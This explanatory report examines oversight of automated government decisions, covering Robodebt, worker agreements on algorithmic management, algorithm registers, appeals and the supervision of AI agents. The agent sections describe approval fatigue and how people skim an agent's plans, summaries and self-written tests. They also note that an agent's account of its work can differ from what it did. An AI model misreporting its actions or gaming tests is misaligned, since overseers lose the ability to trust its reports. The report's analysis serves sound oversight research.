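Lessons from a failure also have to reach people who were not involved in it. After the Royal Commission reported on Robodebt in 2023, Daniel Casey and Maria Maley of the Australian National University (ANU) used freedom of information law to find out what the leaders of all 113 federal public service agencies had told their staff about it. They examined emails, meeting agendas, speaking notes and videos from the six months after the report. ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform* summarises their study.

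Fifty agencies, which employed more than 45,000 people (over 25% of the public service), told their staff nothing about Robodebt. Thirteen of the 16 government departments communicated about it, but Defence, Home Affairs and the department responsible for infrastructure did not. Among other agencies, about half of those without separate corporate status did, as did about a third of those with it.

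Many leaders who did write to their staff played down the need to learn anything. Only four departments openly discussed officials' excessive responsiveness to ministers, which the Royal Commission had identified as a main cause. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, and Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, did better by holding open meetings where staff could respond.

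Robodebt holds lessons even for agencies with no benefit claimants or automated debts, because most departments face pressure to please a minister and the problem of legal advice that nobody wants to hear. Casey and Maley's findings cover what leaders communicated in the first six months, not whether staff in agencies whose leaders said more later became more willing to object. An email from a leader is weak evidence that an agency's culture has changed. But when leaders say nothing, staff have one less thing to cite when they raise a similar concern.

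### Protection or impunity?

If the woman who lost her housing support fell behind on the rent and had to move, she may want somebody to face consequences, and may not care about the office's reporting rates. She may hear "we do not blame individuals" as "nobody will answer for this". Cribb, O'Hara and Waring (2022), in *Improving responses to safety incidents*, argue that people discussing just culture rarely say what justice means. Patients and families also need fair treatment after an incident, and healthcare organisations still struggle to listen to them and involve them.

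The two sides want partly different things, so some of the conflict is avoidable. The reviewer needs to know that she will not lose her job for reporting a fault. The claimant needs her money, an apology and an account of what happened, and the office can provide all three without disciplining the reviewer. It should provide them even if the review finds only honest errors, and should contact the other 299 people without waiting for them to appeal. It can also tell them who is responsible for the rule and when that person corrected it.

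Protection should cover reporting and the honest mistakes people report, but not hiding a known fault. A manager who learns of the refund problem in March and lets refusals continue until July has made a decision, and calling it an error in a later report should not protect him. This limit will apply to senior people more often than to reviewers, because senior people receive warnings from the staff below them and have the power to act. The worst conduct in Robodebt and at the Post Office involved people who had received warnings, so a just culture would not have excused it.

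Confidential reporting can still conflict with a claimant's interests, because a report may contain the evidence she needs to prove her case. If courts can obtain such reports, staff may stop writing them, but if courts cannot, the office may know more about its own fault than the person it harmed does. Aviation deals with this partly by excluding accidents and crimes from protection. A benefits office could keep the reporter's name confidential but disclose the fault, the dates and the number of people affected, although this would not satisfy every claimant or reassure every reviewer.

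Under an Australian rule, officials avoided any sanction by leaving the public service. This gave them a good reason to resign without giving them any reason to report problems, so the case for protecting staff who report problems doesn't support it.

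## What should workers and affected people be able to see and change?

The woman who lost her housing support knew that the extra 300 euros a month was a childcare refund, and the reviewers knew that their screens showed only a total. Either fact could have led the office to the fault, but neither she nor the reviewers had a say in the rule or the software. Employees can gain a say by negotiating with management, usually through a works council or a union. Claimants rarely have a body to negotiate for them, so they depend on what the office publishes, what it tells them by letter and whether an appeal reaches someone who can change the result.

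### Worker representatives in Germany and Norway

A works council is a group of employees elected to represent a company's staff. In Germany it has co-determination rights, which means management needs its agreement for certain measures, including the use of technology that monitors employees' performance or behaviour. The INCODING project's *Case studies report* (2023) adds that the councils' right to information applies without restriction to the automation of personnel management.

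*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compares how worker representatives in call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway, responded to algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. Greco (2023) summarises the results in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*. The German works council secured agreements requiring management to consult it before buying new technology and to outline its digitalisation plans for the next two years. In Norway, management introduced video monitoring that recorded workers' screens. When the union could not reach a compromise, it complained to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which ruled the monitoring unlawful, and management resumed negotiations.

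The German method is better for preventing harm because it starts before the company has spent any money, whereas the Norwegian union could act only after the monitoring had begun. But Doellgast points out that Norway's data protection law covers all workers, while many German workers have a weak works council or no collective agreement.

### What agreements have limited

Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) collected many more agreements in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization. The table shows some of these agreements.

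| Employer | What the agreement limits or requires |
|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | Managers see performance data only for groups of at least five people, and may not ask individuals for theirs |
| IBM Germany (2020) | No automated decisions with immediate effects on employees without human oversight; a council that includes employee representatives reviews AI recommendations and corrects them if necessary |
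| Boliden, a Swedish mining company | Location data carry anonymous numbers, and revealing a name in an emergency requires a union representative's password |
| UPS, United States (2023) | Location and vehicle data cannot be the sole basis for discipline, and the company must disable cameras that face drivers |

Most of these rules limit what managers can find out about individuals. They prevent some bad decisions, such as disciplining a driver over one sensor reading, but do not make the remaining decisions more accurate.

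A few agreements changed what the software did. The GMB union in Britain got the delivery company Hermes to reprogram its payment system so that workers always received at least the minimum wage and got bonuses automatically instead of having to claim them.

Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas used to choose the order in which they cleaned their rooms, until one employer introduced an app that chose it for them. Their union had won the right to bargain over new technology in its 2018 contracts with 34 casino resorts, and it requested the app's data. A member's son wrote a program to search the data, which within a couple of months found hundreds of cases in which a housekeeper had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. Housekeepers also wrote down where the app sent them, mapped its zigzag routes from these notes, and showed the maps to the developers at the bargaining table. The resulting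 agreement gave housekeepers back some control over their work and made excessive workloads easier to detect.

More recent agreements tend to be specific. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* describes new Italian agreements that name particular technologies, such as scheduling software and AI agents in contact centres, and set rules for each. Specific rules make breaches easier to recognise but may need renegotiating when the company changes products. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts reached an agreement in February 2025 that keeps a ban on fully automated machines and guarantees at least one worker for each additional autonomous crane. This protects jobs but does not by itself give the worker control over the crane.

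Doellgast and colleagues conducted 19 interviews and 7 email exchanges, mostly with worker representatives. They found these people through conferences and contacts, so failed negotiations are probably under-represented. Works councillors at Deutsche Telekom and IBM believed that their agreements had improved health and safety and made staff more positive about AI. A union official said that UPS managers now relied less on discipline and more on coaching. Nobody measured whether the companies' decisions became more accurate.

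### Consultation without power

Management can consult people and then ignore them. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the 2020 algorithm for English school grades, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, according to the EDPS.

Even bodies with legal power may lack the knowledge to use it. Doellgast and colleagues cite a study of a German logistics company whose works council won a promise that management would not use new software to cut jobs or raise targets. But workers had no continuing role in setting up the system, because management knew far more about it than they did. German law helps works councils hire an outside AI expert. At the British courier Parcelforce, local union representatives receive the same training in the vehicle-tracking software as depot managers. The Las Vegas union's access to the data probably mattered as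 much as its right to bargain, since without the data the housekeepers would have had only their own notes.

Employers also object that negotiation takes time. Deutsche Telekom limits the delay by having a joint committee decide which purchases are risky enough to need formal negotiation. Britain's Royal Mail agreed to consult its union at the concept stage and to limit trials to 90 days. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed research on European co-determination in general and found that its effects on companies and workers were mostly either zero or small and positive. That counts against both the fear that co-determination paralyses companies and the hope that it achieves a great deal.

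### Taking part in the design

In participatory design, the people who will use a system or live with its results help decide how it works. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tried this with a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh that matches donated food with organisations that distribute it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they thought donations should be shared, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. Each model then in effect counted as a vote on where each donation should go. Participants considered the process fairer, and tests on past donations suggested that the algorithm would also distribute food more fairly than staff had. This is one of the few studies with evidence on results as well as opinions, but it covered one small organisation whose members broadly shared an aim.

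Claimants and a benefits office may disagree about much more than people did in Pittsburgh, and a statute settles many of the questions that participants there could decide for themselves. Claimants can still help test how the office applies the statute. Before the launch, the office could have paid ten former claimants to go through the draft rules with their own bank statements. A parent among them might well have asked whether "regular payments" included childcare refunds.

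### What public registers contain

The Dutch government launched a public register of its algorithms in early 2022, partly under pressure from parliament. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 algorithm descriptions, 40% more than in July 2025, and 513 affiliated organisations. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45. Maastricht had joined but published none, and Gouda had not joined.

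Nobody knows what share of the government's algorithms the 1,450 represent. The tax administration had identified 84 algorithms to consider for publication. By mid-2025 it had dealt with 39 of them, producing 35 entries, according to a finance ministry update on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch site for official publications. The ministry did not expect the benefits agency to finish registering its algorithms until 2026, five years after the government resigned over the childcare benefits affair.

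Some entries have also had empty fields, as the government acknowledged in a 2023 answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says smaller organisations often lag behind because they have little capacity left for managing the technology they adopt. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the responsible minister explained that the government had decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being. He instead asked the government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries.

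Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that central government bodies must use to describe their algorithmic tools. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that each record has a plain summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 published records as of April 2026. The government met its target of publishing records for all the relevant tools it had identified in its departments by March 2025. But the target excluded the public bodies attached to those departments, and any tools that officials had missed or introduced later.

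A duty to publish does not guarantee useful information. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found many of them hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### Publishing how the checking performs

Even a complete register would mainly show that systems exist and how they are supposed to work. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* notes that the British records also describe the role of trained staff, but such a description would not show how many of the errors, if any, those staff correct.

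The benefits office could publish that in June the software made 10,000 decisions, officials read 4,200 of them and changed 300, and 60 appeals succeeded. Readers could then ask why nobody had read the other 5,800. These figures would be more informative than a register entry saying that "an official can change any decision", even though the entry would be true. The office could also publish how many of the errors planted to test its reviewers were caught, and how long it took to correct a known fault.

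Managers might try to improve the published figures without improving the checking, for instance by planting only obvious errors. An outside auditor could prevent this by choosing which errors to plant. But even accurate figures would not show the woman why the office refused her claim.

### Reasons a person can use

The office could write that it had counted 1,900 euros in wages and 300 euros in regular payments from the childcare scheme, a total of 2,200, when the limit was 2,100. She could then see at once what had gone wrong and send a document to prove it. A letter that said only that her income was too high would not show her the mistake.

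*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have led to a different result. A bank might say that it would have granted a loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. This helps the applicant decide what to do next, and the bank doesn't have to reveal its model. It would help the woman less, because learning that she was 100 euros over the limit would not tell her that the office had counted a refund. People need to see the data used in a decision to find errors like this.

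Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, including five bank employees who had to explain loan decisions made by software to customers. Lee and colleagues conclude that such employees need explanations and alternatives they can offer customers, while workers directed by software need to be able to inspect and challenge patterns in its decisions over time. A restaurant worker may accept one bad shift as chance, but would have a better case for challenging the software with three months of records of everyone's shifts.

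Vendors may object that explanations reveal trade secrets. Tech Policy Press' *The ILO Debate on Algorithmic Management Will Define Worker Rights* reports a broader version of this objection from the International Labour Conference in June 2025, where employers' representatives, the United States and China argued that regulating such systems would intrude on commercial matters. Neither of the benefits office's possible letters contains any code, so trade secrets are no reason to withhold the better one. Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle when a claimant suspects that a learned model is biased. The office could then let an independent expert examine the model in confidence, but only if it secured that right in the contract before buying the system.

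The other common objection is that people will exploit what they learn. A claimant who learns that refunds do not count as income and labels hers correctly is using the law as parliament intended. Fraud detection is different, because someone who knew that checks started at 5,000 euros could claim 4,990. An office can keep such thresholds secret but still publish what kinds of data it uses, how many people it investigates and how many of them turn out to have done nothing wrong.

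### Why few appeals do not prove few errors

Suppose the benefits office sends out 3,000 refusals a month after review, and 150 of them are still wrong. If the letter gives only the result, one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals. If it lists the income the office counted, four in ten do, and fewer people appeal without good reason. The table assumes that the tribunal decides every case correctly.

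| | Letter gives only the result | Letter lists the income |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 150 | 150 |
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 15 | 60 |
| Appeals from people correctly refused | 30 | 10 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 33% | 86% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all refusals | 0.5% | 2% |

In both cases 5% of the refusals are wrong. A manager who judged accuracy by successful appeals would think at first that one refusal in 200 was wrong, and then that the office had become four times worse after it improved its letters.

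Something similar happens in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide publicly funded cover mainly for older people, require advance approval for some treatments. KFF (2025), a health policy organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* that insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests that year. Only 11.7% of the refusals led to an appeal, but 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The people who appealed probably had the strongest cases, and some sent new documents, so these results don't show that four in five refusals were mistaken. In a random sample of refusals from June 2019, the health department's inspector general found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. These figures cover refusals whether or not software was involved.

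### What a successful appeal should set off

An appeal can correct a decision only if it reaches someone who did not make that decision, sees the whole file and can change the result. If the software wrongly counted a refund as income, running the claim through it again will repeat the error.

The office should also record why each appeal succeeded. If the claimant supplied new evidence, there may have been no mistake, but a wrong figure or rule probably affects other people. The childcare fault causes 60 wrong refusals a month. If one in ten of these people appeals, the office loses six appeals a month for the same reason. Someone who compared them would notice the refund's payment code in all six files. The office could then search for that code, find the other 54 people and pay them without waiting for them to appeal. Nobody was required to make such a search after tribunals ruled against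 Robodebt.

Appeals miss most overpayments, and people who cannot read the decision letter or who fear the authorities may not appeal at all. An office that relied on appeals to choose which faults to correct would therefore favour confident claimants. Offices also need to check some decisions that nobody has disputed.

Appeals also take time, and a claimant who wins after six months may already have lost her home. The office could first have an official check the disputed figure against the claimant's documents within five working days, and send the case to the tribunal only if the official and the claimant still disagree. At 20 minutes each, 70 checks a month would take about 23 hours, less than 2% of the reviewers' reading time. If the office were demanding money back, it could suspend collection until the official had finished. Some people would appeal only to postpone payment, but a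 five-day delay would cost the office little.

### Acceptance without better decisions

People often accept a decision more readily when they have had a chance to speak, even if speaking made no difference. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students work towards targets that an experimenter set. Students who could give their opinion before the target was set considered the procedure fairest, but those who could speak only afterwards still considered it fairer than those who had no say did.

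Empty explanations can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people nutrition advice from software with a real explanation, an explanation that contained no information, or no explanation. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. The experiment was small and little depended on the advice, but it gives a deployer reason to be careful about using satisfaction surveys to judge explanations.

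Acceptance can help claimants, since someone who understands a correct refusal can stop worrying and plan accordingly. It is harmful when it discourages people from disputing a wrong refusal. If the benefits office introduced a friendlier letter and appeals fell from 45 a month to 20, its managers could not tell from the drop alone whether the office was making fewer mistakes or the letter had persuaded more people to accept them.

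## What should be automated, and how much left to AI agents?

An organisation has most control over an automated system before adopting it, when it can still ask for a different design, leave the work to people or buy nothing. Appeals, registers and better letters can only correct a system already in use. A year after adoption, the organisation has signed a contract, moved its clerks to other jobs and counted the savings in its budget, all of which make the system harder to stop. The decision to adopt matters even more with AI agents, which use tools to carry out a chain of actions rather than make a single recommendation, because people can check much less of what an agent does.

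### Justification before approval

Green found little evidence to support the usual rules on human oversight, and proposed a two-stage procedure for government algorithms in high-stakes decisions. The agency first makes a written case for the algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or a democratically accountable body must then approve this case before the agency may use the algorithm.

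The written case has to show that the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses no matter how accurate the software is, and gives as examples facial recognition and predictive policing, which critics consider unjust in themselves. For other uses, whether to use an algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair, and if its code and training data are open to scrutiny. The more harm an error could do, the stricter the tests should be.

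| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

In the benefits office, comparing a household's income with the limit needs little discretion, but if one refusal in ten is wrong, the software is hardly trustworthy. Deciding whether a family in unusual hardship deserves an exception needs much more discretion, and an official should do it. The office may therefore need different levels of automation for two parts of the same benefit.

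Where people and software share a decision, Green wants the combination tested before launch. The trials could start with laypeople, because such trials are quick and put nobody at risk, and then move on to the officials who will do the job. The agency should go ahead only if the trials suggest that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that officials can oversee it as planned. It also needs a plan for monitoring officials after launch, for instance by checking whether their overrides favour one racial group.

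Such trials need a clear aim. Green criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, which he takes to mean that judges should use risk scores only if the scores do not alter their decisions. No trial could show that this kind of oversight works, because a score that never changes a decision has no purpose.

Green models the second stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want to use surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses, effects and governance. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the proposal. Under a similar rule for algorithms, the leaders who argued for using an algorithm would be accountable if it failed, and it would be harder to blame the official who gave the final sign-off.

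Approval does not guarantee a decent system. The Dutch parliament passed the inflexible childcare benefits law, and a council with no technical staff may approve whatever a department proposes. Trials can show whether officials catch wrong income figures, but they cannot settle which treatment of a family is fair. A long report full of test results may make that choice look less contested than it is. Companies have no city council, but a board or works council could do part of its job.

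### Building in distrust

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust. Elections, courts and limited terms of office rest on the assumption that the people in charge may be incompetent or act from bad motives. His democratic safeguards reduce to six principles when applied to the people who oversee automated systems.

| Principle | Example in the benefits office |
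|---|---|
| Justification | Before the launch, the office shows that its reviewers can catch the software's errors |
| Periodical mandates | An outside auditor serves for three years, and then another firm takes over |
| Collective decisions | Three people from different departments decide whether to restart a suspended system |
| Limited powers | The auditor can order a suspension but cannot rewrite the rules |
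| Justiciability and accountability | A claimant can take a refusal to a tribunal and complain that the review was inadequate |
| Transparency | The office publishes which decisions a person really reviewed and how well reviewers performed in tests |

The principles can conflict. A new auditor is less likely to have grown close to the vendor but has to learn the system from the beginning. People in a group can also make each other's errors worse. Two people are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, because nobody can break a tie. The EU AI Act's two-person rule for face matches may therefore do little to improve judgement, though it could still protect against one corrupt or careless official.

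These arrangements generally address bad motives more than lack of skill, so the office could adopt all six and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

### A pilot that ended in rejection

Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation, and then decided against it. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings its staff could inspect and trained it on about 3,400 earlier welfare investigations.

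In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others even though it did not use nationality, probably because other characteristics carried similar information. The developers reduced this difference by giving some of the past cases more weight in training. The city also consulted its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, and the council opposed the project.

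In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned, and now Dutch nationals and women were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had wanted a system that was fairer and more effective than its caseworkers. It ended the project that November.

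Some of the differences between groups may have been due to chance, since few people in any one group were wrongly flagged among the 1,600 applications. Rejecting the model left the selection to caseworkers, who may have biases of their own. But the pilot gave the city no good reason to switch to the model. It also revealed problems that tests on past cases had missed, while the city could still go back to its old procedure.

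### Keeping a way back

Several years after software is launched, the procedure it replaced may no longer exist. If the benefits office discovered a serious fault and turned its software off, its ten reviewers could decide 2,800 claims a month by hand, at 30 minutes a claim. The other 7,200 would wait, and the office would be under great pressure to turn the software back on before fixing the fault.

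A partial switch-off would be much easier. If the fault affected only refusals, the software could keep issuing approvals, and reviewers could decide nearly all of the other 3,000 claims themselves. For a complete switch-off, the office would need staff it could borrow, a rule for which households come first, and perhaps the power to make provisional payments. It should rehearse a complete switch-off once a year to find problems that a written plan wouldn't reveal, such as staff having forgotten how to request payslips.

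It should also settle in advance what would make it stop. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues for limits built into a system before deployment, including thresholds for human review and for temporary shutdown. In the benefits office, these could be:

- A confirmed fault in a rule. The office holds every decision that uses the rule from the same day.
- Legal advice, even in draft, that a type of decision is unlawful. The system's owner suspends it or explains in writing within ten days why not.
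- A catch rate below the level promised at approval in two tests running.
- A change to the model that the vendor did not announce.
- The end of a two-year approval that nobody has renewed.

The last condition is useful because continuing then takes a decision, whereas Robodebt could carry on for years because nobody decided to end it.

The vendor's contract can make these conditions ineffective. If the office must pay for 10,000 decisions a month whether or not it uses them, each day of suspension shows up in the accounts only as a cost. The contract should let the office suspend all or part of the system without a penalty, return to an earlier version, and export its case files and decision rules in a form that another system can read. It should also require the vendor to help for some months after the contract ends. The office can get these terms most easily before signing, while the vendor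 still wants the sale.

A few organisations are trying to include such matters in the decision to automate. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a scoring method from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander. The method considers automating a role only if the expected net benefit is at least 15%. It then scores the role from 0 to 1 for lost know-how, reduced resilience, exposure to regulation and damage to trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of these rules out full automation. The regulation score includes the cost of bringing human oversight back.

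Their own example shows a danger of averaging. It describes a loan-approval role that has no manual fallback and little ability to detect new kinds of threat, and that three other systems depend on. The role scores about 0.61 for reduced resilience and passes that test, because the score combines the missing fallback with other factors. A deployer would do better to require a working fallback regardless of the other factors.

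Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also measure "automation debt", the share of a process's working time that an organisation has automated. If collecting documents takes 10 minutes, calculating income 10, deciding 4 and writing the letter 6, automating everything except the decision gives a debt of 26/30, or 87%. The method issues a warning at 80%, because automating a process bit by bit can leave nobody who knows the whole of it, even if each change is sensible. But it cancels the warning if a regulator requires a person at any step, even though that person may do little more than sign. The researchers have applied the method only to stylised roles, and its weights reflect the lab's own judgement.

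### What agents change

Suppose the benefits office replaces its software with an agent. For each claim, the agent requests documents, decides which ones are legible, looks up tax data, chooses the payments that count as income, applies the rule and sends a letter. If each claim takes 20 actions, 10,000 claims a month take 200,000 actions. The reviewers' 1,400 hours would allow 25 seconds to review each action.

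Small error rates also add up when a claim takes many actions. If each claim takes 20 actions, 99.8% of actions are right, and errors occur independently, about 4% of claims will contain an error (1 − 0.998^20). This is the same error rate as before, but a reviewer who approved every action would see only one wrong action in 500.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that an agent's user has to do two jobs at once, getting work done and supervising the agent. The user must approve actions while following the agent's plan, tools and intermediate results, which often appear faster than anyone can read them. They call the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve an agent's work stop practising the skills they need to judge it.

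Their position paper includes no new experiment, and the evidence that people lose skills is mixed. The paper does answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act partway through a plan the person may not have followed.

### The limits of approving every action

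The largest figures on approval fatigue come from Anthropic, an AI developer that sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and has an interest in promoting it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That does not prove that users were careless, since most requests were probably harmless.

In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

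The testers' refusals would have added almost nothing to the automatic check, because they stopped only 6 commands that it had allowed. Using both would have caught 89.6%. But the testers were working in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the automatic check blocked in the experiment, a figure that deployers also need. And a command that deletes a database is easier to recognise as dangerous than a mistaken refusal of benefits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

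Anthropic has also published self-reported figures on how people use Claude Code. It says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the time the agent worked without stopping in the longest sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Neither figure measures supervision, because a user may be answering email while the agent works, so an employer cannot use them to decide how many hours of supervision to plan for.

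Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users check fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned which actions need checking, or they may give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

### Checking only the finished work

If people cannot approve every action and instead review only the final result, they do not see the agent's earlier choices. If the agent decided at its third step that a payslip was illegible and left it out, the reviewer sees a file that seems complete and supports the refusal. Santoro makes the same point about cities. A platform that coordinates repairs, traffic and policing may gradually shift resources towards richer districts even though no single decision looks wrong, because somebody set its aims and trade-offs long before.

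Programmers have more experience of supervising agents than most officials. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits beforehand, agreed a plan with the agent, divided the work into small tasks and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agent while it worked.

Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size. When an agent corrected one mistake, it might alter something else, so developers felt they had to read everything again. Some did read every line of important code, but many relied on shortcuts:

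- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, sometimes when the agent had written the tests.
- They skimmed summaries and the agent's stated reasons for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, though two agents can share a mistake.

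Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are sensible. For example, a good test can find a fault that a tired reader would miss. But the last shortcut means that people check least where they are least able to notice a problem. A benefits reviewer who assumed that the agent had considered every document because the file looked complete would be doing much the same as the developers who trusted the plan.

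Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. The developers were also experienced users in well-funded companies. An official who has no tests to run and no say in how the agent works would probably find it harder to supervise.

### Fewer approvals and firmer limits

Human judgement seems to be more useful during planning than in the middle of the work. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers put most of their supervision into the plan, including what the agent should not do, so they had less to supervise later. This fits Anthropic's figures, in which users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3% of requests for single actions. The difference suggests that users were reading the plans, but it does not show that they caught more errors, because some may have rejected a plan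 after changing their minds.

Developers also say they want fewer interruptions. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at important milestones, and 2 preferred to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, respondents wanted agents to be reliable, bounded, observable and reversible before giving them more autonomy. These are preferences, and people may prefer a form of supervision because it is less work.

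This suggests that a public agency should require human approval only for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo. The benefits office could let the agent collect documents and draft letters, but require an official's approval for every refusal and every demand for repayment. With 3,000 refusals a month, reviewers would have 28 minutes for each, compared with 25 seconds per action if they had to review every action. The approval screen should list the documents that the agent left out as well as those it used. Claims would be approved without a human decision, so the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions would apply to those approvals.

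Limits on scope and spending work even when nobody is watching. The agent might have no access to bank details, no authority to contact landlords or employers, and a limit of 1,000 euros per payment. It might also have to stop after 200 refusals in a day, when the usual number is about 150. The daily limit would contain a sudden failure, but it would not catch the childcare refund fault, which causes only about three wrong refusals a day, too few to stand out among the rest.

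To catch slow faults, the office needs to review samples of complete cases, from the first document request to the letter, because the letters alone would not reveal the discarded payslip. The samples should include approvals that no official saw. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's account of its work can differ from what it did, so the office also has to keep a record of the agent's actions that does not depend on the agent's summary.

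Each agent also needs a named owner with the power to narrow its permissions or withdraw it. Assigning an owner is harder than with older software, because an agent may move between tasks that belong to different departments. If it misreads tax data, chooses the wrong rule and writes to the wrong address, three managers could each reasonably say that most of the failure happened outside their department. The owner should therefore be accountable for the whole sequence of tasks, and anyone who wants to give the agent a new tool should need the owner's consent.

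Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an agent's work should not benefit from the approval. A caseworker who uses the agent to clear her own queue has a reason to accept its refusals, so a colleague should review them. Time limits and rotation would also help, given how quickly the testers' attention declined in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may use people's approvals to train an agent. If tired people approve whatever reads well, training may favour well-written summaries over correct work. A deployer should therefore not treat a high approval rate as evidence that an agent performs well, especially if the contract pays the vendor for a high rate.

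The evidence for these measures is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports asking for fewer approvals, but it did not test whether people do better when asked for only a few. The case for spending limits and named owners rests mainly on reasoning and on experience with other systems. Nearly all the research concerns programmers, who can usually run the code and see whether it works.

### The Emirates' plan for agents

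The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that it would run half of its government services on AI agents within two years. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the plan reckless. As they describe it, the AI will be an "executive partner" that makes decisions, acts on them and adjusts itself as it goes, without human intervention. The government says people come first, but it will judge ministries partly by how quickly they adopt AI.

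Ramos and Stojmenova Duh fear that an agent could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed, and that a sequence of automated steps would make the cause hard to trace. They also expect that people would have to prove their innocence to a system they cannot question. Their American examples are Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses' assessments of home care and some severely disabled people lost 20% to 50% of their care. Courts eventually stopped both systems.

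Their evidence is weaker for agents than for automation in general, because none of their cases involved an agent. They also blame the Dutch childcare debts on a self-learning system, although that system did not set the size of any debt. An agent's steps can still be traced if the government requires complete records. The concern about scale is harder to answer, because a two-year deadline leaves little time to run pilots, correct faults and train people to take over when an agent fails.

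The risk depends on which half of its services the government chooses. Renewing a driving licence needs little discretion, and an agent could save people hours of queuing without much risk. Deciding whether a migrant worker may stay in the country is far more serious, because an error could leave him without legal status before anyone reads his complaint. Green's procedure would require a separate justification for using an agent in each service, and some services would not meet that requirement. A target of half of all services sets the amount of automation before those justifications are made, so a ministry that finds an agent unsuitable still has to help meet the target.

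## How can an organisation tell whether its oversight works?

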